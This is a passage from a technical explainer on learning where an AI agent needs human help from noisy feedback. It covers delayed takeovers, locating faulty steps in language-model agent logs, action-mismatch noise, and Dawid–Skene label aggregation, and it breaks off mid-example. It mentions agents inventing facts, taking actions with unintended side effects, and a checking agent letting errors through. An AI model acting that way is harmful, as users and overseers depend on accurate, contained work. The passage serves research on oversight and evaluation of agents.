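A late interruption can produce two wrong labels. Suppose a self-driving car fails to pull over for an ambulance and the safety driver takes a second to react. By then the car observes an empty junction, so "large white vehicle ahead" gets the label "acceptable" and "empty junction ahead" gets the label "unacceptable". If the agent treats a single "unacceptable" label as proof, it will ask for help at empty junctions from then on.

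The classic remedy for delayed feedback comes from TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009 for agents that learn from a person's running evaluations. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that TAMER assumes a probability distribution for the person's delay and spreads each signal over earlier steps. Each step's share, or credit, is the probability that the signal was aimed at it. Suppose the agent takes five steps a second and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Three earlier steps then get a third of the signal each. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) adds that if the person sends several signals, a step's label is the sum of its credits.

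Another version keeps each signal whole, and the learner adjusts its predictions for recent steps until their weighted sum matches the signal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes both versions. The review notes that the best delay distribution is unclear and largely unexplored, and that many researchers use a uniform one bounded by average human reaction time. According to *DQN-TAMER* (2018), delay also varies with concentration and the complexity of the situation. That paper found that feedback could harm learning if the agent treated it as immediate, and that assuming some delay helped even when the assumed distribution was wrong.

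A rule that treats one "unacceptable" label as decisive is hard to apply to a third of a label. Repetition helps identify the true fault, because it appears in the window before every interruption while the steps around it change. But if the same harmless step always follows the fault, timing alone can't distinguish the two.

Reaction time accounts for only part of the delay. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, assume that the judge adds up the errors in a recent window of steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold α. If a car drifts out of its lane with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. An attentive judge with α = 2 takes over at the second step, and a distracted one with α = 12 takes over at the fifth. The researchers also saw human experts in their sessions fail to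 react in time, wait to see whether the agent would recover, and take over too late to prevent a crash.

The later a judge takes over, the more harmless steps are mixed in with the bad ones before the takeover. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare stretches of driving instead of labelling steps. If the judge was at least as tolerant during an interrupted stretch as during an uninterrupted one, the interrupted stretch must have the higher total error. They use many such comparisons to learn an error score for single actions, and report fewer crashes in simulated driving with no loss of performance. The method relies on experts saying afterwards how tolerant or late they were, which is easier than naming the faulty step but still depends on honest self-observation.

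*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on when people interrupt. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. At each step, the researchers estimated the value of the robot's action relative to the best available one. This ratio was nearly the same where people took over as where they didn't. People took over after stretches in which the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen, so they were reacting to a lack of progress rather than to an unusually bad action.

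This is a problem for the 2018 and 2020 experiments, because the simulated judge of Ramakrishnan and colleagues rejects an action exactly when that action alone loses too much value. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared a judge of roughly that kind with one that interrupts when progress stalls, and used each to rank six learning algorithms. Only the progress-based judge's ranking matched the ranking from real users perfectly. However, the comparison involved only eight people and six algorithms, and the researchers tuned the progress-based judge on data from real people. The tasks also rarely called for an instant reaction. A safety driver who sees a pedestrian is unlikely to wait for progress to stall, and the threshold model of Zhu and colleagues allows for this, since a single large error can exceed α by itself.

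The takeovers in *Q-OIL* were also poor demonstrations, because people's corrective actions were worse than the reference policy's and did not consistently improve the situation. An interruption is therefore fair evidence that something recently went wrong, but weak evidence about which action was wrong or what the right one would have been.

### Finding the faulty step in a long log

Judges often review a language-model agent's work after the run is over. The log of a coding task may have more than a hundred steps, and the judge has to find the one that caused the failure. Judges can reread the log at their own pace, so the difficulty of locating the fault doesn't come from time pressure.

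Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, for the paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, they named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, and noted whether they were certain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded, and afterwards checked each other's work. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, which together comes to about 27 minutes per log. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their annotations, and still disagreed on some of those when they voted.

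Part of the difficulty is how the fault is defined. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and every later one. If there are several such errors, they choose the earliest. Read literally, this definition nearly always selects the first mistake in the log, even one the agent soon corrected, because the task would also have succeeded if everything had gone correctly from that point. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, use the same definition but tell annotators to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected.

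Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent assigned to check it lets it through, they blame the checker, whereas under the 2025 definition, the fault is the invention. Two careful judges using different definitions can therefore label different steps in the same log while both following their instructions correctly. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids the choice by letting annotators mark every step that contributed to the failure.

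Other projects have measured how often people agree. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and *TRAJDEBUG* report agreement on the faulty step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers coding agents, and its annotators also labelled where a chain of errors began and how it developed. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its annotators marked the root cause and the first visible sign of failure as separate steps, but its agreement figures are for whether the run succeeded. Every coefficient in the table is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

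| Source | Runs | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 220 failures, mixed tasks | Responsible component | 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 220 | Decisive step | 0.64 |
| Qi and colleagues | 400 failures, customer service | Decisive step | 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues | 86 failures, coding | Decisive step | 0.67 |
| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 failures, coding | Several labels per run | 0.78 to 0.94 |
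| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 30% sample of runs by three agents | Whether the run succeeded | 0.77 to 0.88 |

Some of these figures make the judges look more reliable than they are. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and dropped the 24 in which no two of the three annotators chose the same step, so 0.67 describes only the easier cases. Their annotators also saw suggestions from three language models before deciding. In *Failure as a Process*, a language model drafted the annotations and two people then reviewed them independently, so the reviewers may have agreed partly because they started from the same draft.

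Length seems to matter too. The customer-service runs average 29 steps and the coding runs 120. Qi and colleagues also had three people mark every mistake in 50 failed runs from earlier collections. All three marked the same 7.62 mistakes per run on average, of which one was decisive. Agents later repaired 62% of the others. Someone who stops at the first mistake they find will therefore often label the wrong step. Agreement on what counted as a mistake was only 0.54, although annotators had to cite evidence for each one.

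Faults are even harder to find when the log is incomplete. Chen and colleagues re-examined the 184 logs from 2025, which contain what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received, and judged that a developer could not reliably find the fault in at least 21% of them. In their own collection, a language-model agent found the decisive step in 30% of cases with the full record, and in 17% without the inputs and the system description.

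Language models cannot yet replace human judges in locating the fault. The best method in the 2025 tests found the exact step 14.2% of the time. In the 2026 tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found it in 10% of the coding runs when given only the log and told that the run had failed. When it also had the task specification and the failing test cases, its choice matched the final human label in 56% of runs. Some of that gain may come from annotators following its suggestion, which they saw before deciding. *ReCast* (2026) uses a vote among three models to label 1,496 failed runs. All the valid votes agreed on 766 runs and two out of three agreed on another 346, which left 384 for people to review. Agreement among the models does not show that they are right, because they may make the same errors.

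For learning blind spots, it may be better to let judges label a stretch of steps than to force them to name one. A judge may be confident only that the fault lies somewhere between steps 40 and 50, and can label that whole stretch. This is a standard multiple-instance problem, with the stretch as the bag and the steps as its instances. Unlike with the vans and ambulances, the learner can often tell these instances apart. The rule that a negative bag contains only negative instances is less safe, because agents repair many of their own mistakes, so a run that ended well may still contain actions that a judge would have rejected.

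## Action-mismatch noise, or differences that are not errors

A judge can produce a false label without making any mistake, by performing the task differently from the agent. In compared demonstrations, the agent learns only whether its intended action matches the judge's. Suppose the judge is driving and changes lane to pass a slow van. If the agent would have stayed behind the van, it records its own action as "unacceptable", although staying behind was also acceptable. Action-mismatch noise consists of such labels, where the agent's action π(o) differs from the judge's action in a real state s, but A(s, π(o)) = 0.

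Action-mismatch noise makes safe observations look like blind spots, the reverse of state-representation noise, which makes blind spots look safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that an agent that doesn't allow for action-mismatch noise will treat many safe situations as dangerous. Labels inferred by comparing demonstrations with the agent's own actions contain both kinds of noise, so neither label is conclusive. An "acceptable" label may come from an encounter with a van, and an "unacceptable" one may come from a driver who likes overtaking.

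### How many labels it takes

Suppose the driver's action differs harmlessly from the agent's in 30% of encounters with non-ambulances, and always differs when the vehicle is an ambulance. A safe observation, such as "small red car ahead", then gets 30% "unacceptable" labels. If 10% of large white vehicles are ambulances and the rest are vans, "large white vehicle ahead" gets 37% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3).

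A single mismatch is very weak evidence, raising a prior of 0.2 to only 0.24. If the agent still treated one "unacceptable" label as proof, it would have a 97% chance of flagging the small red car within ten labels.

The agent therefore has to compare shares of labels, and the gap between 30% and 37% is small. With n labels, the standard error of a share near 30% is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), so two standard errors equal the gap of 0.07 when n is about 170. With that many labels, an agent that flags any share more than two standard errors above 30% would catch this blind spot only about half the time. Catching it 95% of the time takes about 600 labels.

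Let d be the share of harmless differences and f, as before, the share of harmful encounters. The gap is f(1 − d), and it reaches two standard errors when the sample size n is roughly 4d / (f²(1 − d)).

| Harmless differences d | Labels needed if f = 0.1 | Labels needed if f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 4,400 |
| 30% | 170 | 17,000 |
| 60% | 600 | 60,000 |

The agent needed 29 direct labels for a 95% chance of seeing a fault with f = 0.1, and 299 for one with f = 0.01. A fault ten times rarer takes ten times as many direct labels but a hundred times as many labels from compared demonstrations. Compared demonstrations are therefore a poor way to find rare faults, even when each label is cheap.

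### Uneven noise

These figures assume that the agent knows the 30% and that harmless differences are equally common everywhere, but on real roads their frequency varies. Nearly everyone does the same thing at a red light, while a driver on an empty three-lane road may reasonably be in any lane. If the driver differs harmlessly from the agent 45% of the time at some safe observation, the agent will judge that observation more dangerous than the large white vehicle, and more labels will make it more confident in this mistake.

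Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw the effect of this unevenness in the game Catcher. Their demonstrator always took the best action, so the agent and demonstrator never differed on the left half of the screen, where the game matched the agent's training. On the right half, they sometimes differed harmlessly. The safe observations therefore formed two groups, one with no mismatches and one with some. The method for estimating true labels grouped the second with the blind spots.

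Ramakrishnan and colleagues then used a demonstrator who picked at random among the acceptable actions. This added mismatches everywhere, but they report that with 50,000 labels, the accuracy of the estimated labels rose from 0.477 to 0.929. Safe observations now all had similar shares of mismatches, so the blind spots stood out. With few labels, this demonstrator lowered accuracy, because the shares were still too uncertain to tell apart.

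The problem is harder when the agent is imperfectly trained. If it always intends the second-best action in some state and the demonstrator always takes the best, every label for that state is "unacceptable", even if the second-best action is harmless. The researchers found many safe observations labelled this way. No statistical method can tell from these labels alone that they are safe, because a blind spot can produce exactly the same labels.

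### Strict and lenient standards

The amount of noise depends on how large a loss the judge would tolerate. Suppose the demonstrator takes the best action in ten states. The agent intends the same action in four of them, and in the other six its intended action loses 1, 1, 2, 3, 8 and 50 units of long-run value. The agent records six "unacceptable" labels. All six are correct if the judge accepts only the best action. Four are false if the judge tolerates losses below 5 units, and five are false if the judge tolerates losses below 10, which leaves only the loss of 50 as a real error.

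The six labels are the same in each case, and only the standard changes. A strict standard removes action-mismatch noise because it counts every difference from the demonstrator's action as an error, provided that the demonstrator always takes the best action and no two actions tie for best. A lenient standard increases the noise because it accepts more actions that differ from the demonstrator's.

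Developers should not necessarily prefer strict judges. A model trained on strict labels may be accurate but of little use, because it has the agent ask for help as readily over a loss of 1 unit as over a loss of 50. If each request takes one unit of a person's attention, as assumed earlier, asking for help over a loss of 1 unit gains nothing.

Steering and braking are also hard to compare because they vary continuously. If a driver turns the wheel by 3.0 degrees and an agent would have turned it by 3.1, the actions don't match exactly. Comparing them requires a tolerance, and limiting the size of the difference is a crude substitute for limiting the harm. A tenth of a degree doesn't matter on an open road but may matter beside a cyclist.

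### Asking the judge about each difference

The direct remedy is to use reviewed demonstrations, in which the judge corrects every false "unacceptable" label to "acceptable". How well a model learns from them also depends on which states the demonstrator visits, which is a separate problem with trajectories.

Reviewing only the mismatches takes less effort than judging every step. In the example, 37% of encounters with large white vehicles produce a mismatch, and 27% of those mismatches (0.1 / 0.37) involve an ambulance. A judge who reviews ten mismatches has a 96% chance of finding at least one ambulance. Without the comparison, the judge would have to assess 29 encounters for a 95% chance. The driver still has to pass about 27 large white vehicles to produce ten mismatches, so the comparison doesn't save driving time.

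The review only works if the judge can still tell what the real state was. A log entry from the agent that reads "large white vehicle ahead, driver pulled over, agent would have driven on" omits the deciding fact, that the vehicle was an ambulance. The judge needs a recording that shows the ambulance, or a good memory of the drive.

### Features that the person uses and the agent ignores

When nobody is available to review the mismatches, the agent can try to work out which ones matter. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to do this without assuming a perfect judge. The person in its setting makes random slips and also has blind spots, which are states where the person's own action loses more than a threshold ε of long-run value. For example, a driver used to quiet roads may handle ambulances well but motorway lorries badly.

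Here, the agent can perceive many features but has learned to ignore those that made no difference in the simulator. Some of the ignored features, such as the colour of the trees, don't matter in the real world either. The method first looks for the ones that do.

It begins with behaviour cloning, training a model to predict the person's action from the features of the state. It uses logistic regression and keeps every feature with a non-zero weight as one the person seems to use. Many of these features will be redundant. For example, the clone may give weight to a camera's car detector when the agent already gets the same information from a proximity sensor.

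A greedy search removes the redundant features. It starts with the features the agent uses and those the person seems to use, and measures how accurately a model predicts the demonstrations from all of them. It then leaves out each of the person's extra features in turn, retraining the model each time. If the model predicts at least as well with the best of these smaller sets as with the full set, the search drops the feature left out of that smaller set and starts another round. Suppose the model predicts 95% of a driver's actions with the full set. If accuracy stays at 95% without the camera's car detector but falls to 88% without "ambulance nearby", the search drops the car detector and keeps "ambulance nearby". The person's extra features that remain at the end are the missing features, and each is active in the states where it is present.

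The method then assigns two labels to each state, one for the agent and one for the person.

| Where the state comes from | What the comparison finds | Label for the agent | Label for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The person's predicted action loses more than ε | Safe | Blind spot |
| Simulator | The person's predicted action loses ε or less | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstration | The actions match | Safe | Safe |
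| Demonstration | The actions differ and a missing feature is active | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstration | The actions differ and no missing feature is active | Safe | Blind spot |

The two sources of data differ because the agent has Q-values for the simulator, where the researchers assume it acts optimally. It can therefore calculate how much reward the person's action would lose and ignore harmless differences. The demonstrations come without rewards, so the method has to use the active feature instead. If the driver and the agent differ near an ambulance, the driver is probably reacting to something the agent ignores. If they differ where the agent uses every relevant feature, the method assumes the driver made a mistake.

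Simulated data is plentiful and demonstrations are scarce, so a model trained on both as they stand would see far too many human blind spots. The method corrects this by estimating three shares of the real world: α_a for the agent's blind spots, α_h for the person's, and α_n for states that either can handle. It assumes that the simulator contains only the last two kinds and the demonstrations only the first and third. This gives three equations:

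> share of human blind spots in the simulator = α_h / (α_h + α_n)
>
> share of agent blind spots in the demonstrations = α_a / (α_a + α_n)
>
> α_a + α_h + α_n = 1

If a third of the simulator states are human blind spots and a third of the demonstrated states are agent blind spots, the agent and the person each have blind spots in a quarter of the real world, and either can act in the remaining half. The researchers resample the data to match these shares and train one classifier for each party. In the real world, the agent acts when its predicted probability of a blind spot is no higher than the person's, and otherwise the person acts.

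### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the method on a variant of Catcher and on a simulated three-lane motorway. The "person" was again a program, trained by reinforcement learning on its own limited version of the task. In the driving task, the agent trained with cars and lorries but no ambulances, while the person had trouble near lorries. Both tasks contained 20 distracting features that differed between the simulator and the real world but did not affect which action was right.

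In both tasks, sharing control earned almost as much reward as an ideal hand-off rule that had learned from real-world rewards, and far more than the agent or the person earned alone. Selecting features was essential. In the driving task, the trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues skipped the selection, the model associated red trees with the agent's blind spots and always gave the person control.

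In another test, the simulated person acted at random in a growing share of driving states. The method's rewards fell, but less than those of the alternatives. The learned rule even beat the "ideal" one, which assumed a person who makes no random errors. This supports giving the agent control where neither party has a known weakness. It doesn't show how much the feature test contributes by itself, because none of the comparisons counted every mismatch against the agent while keeping the rest of the method the same.

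### Cases where the rule fails

In the original ambulance example, the agent has no feature for ambulances. The driver pulls over where the agent would have driven on, and no missing feature is active because none exists. The rule therefore labels the agent safe and records the driver's correct action as a human error. The hand-off rule would then favour the agent in the situation where it is wrong.

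The published formula leads to the same label in a different way, because it compares the agent's action with the clone's prediction rather than with the driver's action. The clone uses the agent's features, so it can't recognise ambulances either. Most large white vehicles are vans, and the driver usually drives on behind them, so the clone predicts driving on behind all of them. The mismatch therefore disappears before the feature test can apply. In effect, the clone takes a majority vote over the driver's actions, and the ambulance cases are outvoted, as they were in the vote over labels.

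Like the earlier work, the method needs features that correlate with the blind spots. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a noisy feature that picks out 30% of ambulances lets the model hand over control for those 30%. The other 70% remain in the position just described.

The rule can also count harmless differences as blind spots. Suppose the driver always changes lane behind a bus to get a better view of the road, while the agent, which doesn't distinguish buses from other vehicles, would safely stay behind. "Bus ahead" predicts the driver's action, so the greedy search keeps it, and every mismatch behind a bus counts as an agent blind spot. The rule filters out random differences, but it treats a person's habits as knowledge that the agent lacks. For drivers with many such habits, most of the action-mismatch noise would remain.

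The method's design creates two further limits. Its greedy search may discard features that matter only in combination, though the researchers saw no serious loss from this in their tests. The method also leaves out states in which both parties are wrong, so a match with a fallible demonstrator is not a reliable sign of safety. If neither the driver nor the agent recognises black ice, both drive on, their actions match, and the agent learns that driving on was safe.

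### When a correct run departs from the reference

A language-model agent can usually book a flight or edit a file successfully in many ways. Developers often check its work against a reference, such as an expected answer or final state, and any such check can mistake a different solution for a failure. This mistake is action-mismatch noise in the judgement of a whole run.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens to agents that operate websites. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, by agents built on four language models. For each run, they recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. The researchers compared the experts' judgements of success with the results of the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

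The checks rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one of these runs, a user asked for the national park nearest to the largest city in Maine, and the agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The check failed the run because it accepted only the park's name. The checks were better at excluding failures, since the experts considered 83.8% of the runs that passed to be successful.

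The false rejections also affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts judged 42.3% of GPT-4o's runs successful, but the checks passed only 25.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 33.3% and 29.5%, so the checks ranked the weaker agent first. Correcting all scores by the same amount would not fix the ranking.

A language model can judge more flexibly, but the ones Lù and colleagues tested made the opposite error. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so over 30% of the runs each one passed were failures according to the experts. The model they examined most closely also flagged too many side effects. Experts had marked a side effect in only 6.5% to 7.2% of the runs it flagged, depending on what it saw of the web page. These results show that one judge can be both too lenient about success and too strict about harm, but the figures are a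 poor guide to current models because the judges date from 2024 and early 2025.

The experts' own labels are fairly consistent. A second annotator reviewed GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed about success in 89.3% of cases. If both annotators passed about 42% of the runs, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, so 89.3% corresponds to about 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This check covered only success, for one agent on one benchmark. Agreement about side effects, which are more relevant to whether behaviour is acceptable, could well be lower.

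A verdict on a whole run is a weak label for its steps. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a dataset of runs by computer-using agents, annotators mark bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. They label only the steps most critical to the outcome, which keeps the work manageable but leaves most actions unlabelled.

### Two labels for the same conduct

For unsafe behaviour there is often no reference, and experts may disagree about what counts as unsafe. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes this disagreement explicit in ASSEBench, a dataset of 2,293 records of agents at work. Of these, 1,476 concern safety (harm the agent causes unintentionally) and 817 concern security (deliberate attacks on the agent). Five experts took part in labelling the records as safe or unsafe, with an extra mark for ambiguous ones.

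The researchers then labelled the ambiguous safety records twice more, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one, which gave two complete sets of labels for the same 1,476 records. The strict and lenient judges in the two games differed in a similar way, but their standards were cutoffs on long-run value, while these are written criteria. The table shows how accurately three language models judged the records under each standard. "With examples" refers to the researchers' method, explained below.

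| Model acting as judge | Strict | Lenient | Strict, with examples | Lenient, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Claude looks like the best judge by the strict standard and the worst by the lenient one, because its alarms about borderline conduct count as correct only under the strict standard. The gaps between the two scores also suggest how common such conduct is. Gemini's accuracy changes by 14.6 points between the standards, so if it gave the same verdicts both times, at least that share of the records, about one in seven, must have different labels. This proportion shouldn't be applied to agents in general, because the dataset's makers deliberately kept difficult cases.

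Luo and colleagues reduce the gap by showing the model how the standard applies. Their method selects representative records, roughly a tenth of the dataset, and has the model write reasoning that leads to the correct label for each. For each new record, it adds the three most similar examples to the model's instructions. Gemini then did equally well by both standards. The test records were not among the examples but came from the same dataset, so the method may do less well with unfamiliar kinds of conduct. It also depends on the examples being labelled correctly.

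Individual annotators matched the final labels on the security records 94.3% of the time on average. The borderline safety records are probably harder. *DRAFT* (2026), a later paper on automatic safety judgements, attributes ASSEBench's difficulty to subtle threats, small failures that add up, and unclear boundaries on which experts may disagree. An "ambiguous" mark shows that a case is borderline, but not whether the experts split evenly or one disagreed with the other four.

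The standard matters even more when a developer pools labels from several judges. Suppose half the judges are strict and half are lenient, and nobody records which are which. A borderline action then gets contradictory labels that look like state-representation noise. If the agent treats a single "unacceptable" label as proof that an action is unacceptable, it learns the strictest judge's standard.

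## Aggregating noisy labels with the Dawid–Skene method

An agent with contradictory labels has to estimate both which of its observations are blind spots and how often blind spots and safe observations each get the label "unacceptable". It needs to identify the blind spots to count those two rates, but it needs the rates to work out, using Bayes' rule, which observations are probably blind spots. The Dawid–Skene method starts from a rough guess about the observations, estimates the rates from that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

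### Error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the method for patient records, which contain errors that nobody can check against true answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses the original data. Five anaesthetists read the same forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them did so three times, several weeks apart.

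The original method gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label to each true class. Let p_k be the share of items in class k, y_ij the label that annotator j gives to item i, and θ_j(k, y) the probability that annotator j gives label y to an item of class k. The probability that item i belongs to class k is then proportional to

> p_k × (product over all annotators j of θ_j(k, y_ij))

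Because each judge has a separate matrix, the method can weigh the same label differently depending on who gave it, whereas a majority vote counts every label equally. Suppose a strict judge rejects 80% of harmful actions and 40% of harmless ones, while a lenient judge rejects 50% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. A rejection by the strict judge then doubles the odds that the action was harmful (0.8 / 0.4), and one by the lenient judge multiplies them by 25 (0.5 / 0.02).

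The repeated estimation is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM). Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", because no round makes the estimates fit the data worse. However, it can settle on a solution that fits better than similar ones but is not the best overall.

Estimating a separate matrix for each annotator also takes a lot of data. With five anaesthetists and four classes, the model has 63 numbers to estimate (12 for each anaesthetist and 3 for the class shares) from only 315 ratings. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by adding about eight imaginary ratings per annotator and class, 60% of them correct. If the true classes were known, an annotator who got three out of three right would have an estimated accuracy of about 0.71 instead of 1.

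### One confusion matrix for all the labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the Dawid–Skene method because it has few parameters, handles sparse data and had worked consistently well on other problems. They pool all the labels into a single confusion matrix, which reduces the parameters to three: the share of observations that are blind spots, and the rates of "unacceptable" labels at blind spots and at safe observations.

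For blind spots, the confusion matrix no longer describes a person's mistakes, because contradictory labels for the same blind spot can all be correct. The method's estimated error rate is mostly the share of encounters in which the agent's action happens to be harmless.

Let observation i have n_i labels, of which u_i are "unacceptable", and let q_i be the current probability that it is a blind spot. The method starts with the share of "unacceptable" labels:

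> q_i = u_i / n_i

The M step estimates the prior p and the rates of "unacceptable" labels at blind spots (b) and at safe observations (c). With N observations in total, and sums over all of them:

> p = (sum of q_i) / N
>
> b = (sum of q_i × u_i) / (sum of q_i × n_i)
>
> c = (sum of (1 − q_i) × u_i) / (sum of (1 − q_i) × n_i)

An observation with q_i = 0.6 therefore contributes 60% of its labels to the blind-spot rate and 40% to the safe rate. The E step then applies Bayes' rule to each observation:

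> B_i = p × b^u_i × (1 − b)^(n_i − u_i)
>
> S_i = (1 − p) × c^u_i × (1 − c)^(n_i − u_i)
>
> q_i = B_i / (B_i + S_i)

The new probabilities go back into the M step. Once they stop changing, each observation gets its more probable class as an estimated label, with a measure of confidence. A classifier trained on these labels predicts blind spots among unlabelled observations.

### A round by hand

Suppose an agent has four observations with five labels each. "Small red car ahead" and "bus ahead" have no "unacceptable" labels, "large white vehicle ahead" has one, and "roadworks ahead" has three. The starting probabilities are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6.

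In the M step, the prior is (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.2. The blind-spot rate is (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3) / (0.8 × 5) = 2 / 4 = 0.5, and the safe rate is (0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) / (3.2 × 5) = 2 / 16 = 0.125.

In the E step, B is 0.2 × 0.5^5 = 0.00625 for every observation, because a blind spot is currently equally likely to get either label. For the large white vehicle, S is 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.875^4 = 0.0586, so its new probability of being a blind spot is 0.00625 / (0.00625 + 0.0586), or about 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.84 for the roadworks and 0.015 for each of the other two observations.

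Further rounds change the numbers but not the classifications. The prior settles at 0.31, the blind-spot rate at 0.52 and the safe rate at 0.06. The large white vehicle ends at 0.21, so the method classifies it as safe and treats its one "unacceptable" label as a false alarm.

### The constraint for direct labels

That conclusion is reasonable if the labels come from compared demonstrations, where a harmless difference can produce an "unacceptable" label. It is wrong if they come from corrections or reviewed demonstrations and the judge makes no mistakes, because a safe observation can then never get that label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix c at 0 and estimate only p and b.

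When c = 0, any observation with an "unacceptable" label has S = 0, so its probability of being a blind spot is 1. For an observation with only "acceptable" labels, the E step reduces to the earlier formula for a run of such labels, except that the method now estimates the prior and the share of harmful encounters from the data.

| Observation | "Unacceptable" labels out of 5 | Start | After one round | Final | Final, with c = 0 |
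|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red car | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Large white vehicle | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Roadworks | 3 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1 |

The same labels therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the large white vehicle, depending on the assumption about the noise. These 20 labels can't show which assumption is right, so the choice has to be based on how the agent collected them.

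The constraint also makes the red car and the bus look less safe. Once the large white vehicle counts as a definite blind spot, the estimated prior rises to 0.56. The estimated blind-spot rate falls to 0.36, so five "acceptable" labels become weaker evidence of safety.

When all observations have the same number of labels, the method amounts to choosing a cutoff for how many must be "unacceptable". A majority vote always requires three out of five. With the final rates above, the unconstrained method requires two, and the constrained method requires one. Dawid–Skene's advantage over a majority vote is that the data help to set the cutoff.

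A cutoff of one is risky with a human judge, who may interrupt late and so label an empty junction "unacceptable". A compromise is to fix c at a small value instead of 0. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable actions, and the other two numbers stay as the unconstrained method estimated them, the probability for the large white vehicle is a little over one half. A second "unacceptable" label would then bring it close to 1, which seems sensible for a careful but fallible judge.

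### The comparison in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the method with a majority vote and with a baseline that uses every label as a separate training example, without aggregation. In each case they used the same training procedure for the classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

Leaving the labels unaggregated distorts the estimated share of blind spots. Suppose 20 of 100 observations are blind spots, the judge gives direct labels, and the agent's action is harmful in a tenth of its encounters with each blind spot. If every observation has the same number of labels, only 2% of the labels are "unacceptable". A classifier trained on single labels would therefore underestimate the share of blind spots by a factor of ten.

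The researchers ran the whole experiment 25 times with increasing numbers of labels. They measured the F1 score on labelled observations, giving more weight to those the agent's policy visits often. They focused on feedback with action-mismatch noise because simple rules already handle direct labels.

| Source of labels | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, compared | Dawid–Skene much better than both baselines | Dawid–Skene much better than both baselines |
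| Compared demonstrations | Dawid–Skene better than both baselines | Dawid–Skene equal to majority vote, much better than no aggregation |

On random states, aggregation could almost entirely make up for action-mismatch noise. With a lenient judge, the F1 score on labelled observations was 0.837 for compared labels and 0.825 for direct ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues think this is because the random labels were spread evenly over the observations, which let the method recover the prior and the confusion matrix.

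The tie with majority vote matters more in practice, because compared demonstrations are the easiest feedback to collect and a lenient judge is more useful than a strict one. Many safe observations had "unacceptable" labels in that condition, and the method could not fully separate them from the blind spots. Matching majority vote is also a low standard, because majority vote handles rare faults badly.

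### Why imperfect demonstrators help

In Catcher, the accuracy of the estimated labels rose from 0.477 to 0.929 when the demonstrator was imperfect and varied among the acceptable actions instead of always taking the best one, even though this variation added harmless mismatches.

The invented numbers below show how this can happen. There are 100 observations with 200 labels each, and chance variation is left out.

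| Group | Observations | "Unacceptable" labels each, perfect demonstrator | "Unacceptable" labels each, imperfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, left half of the screen | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Safe, right half | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Blind spots | 10 | 100 | 100 |

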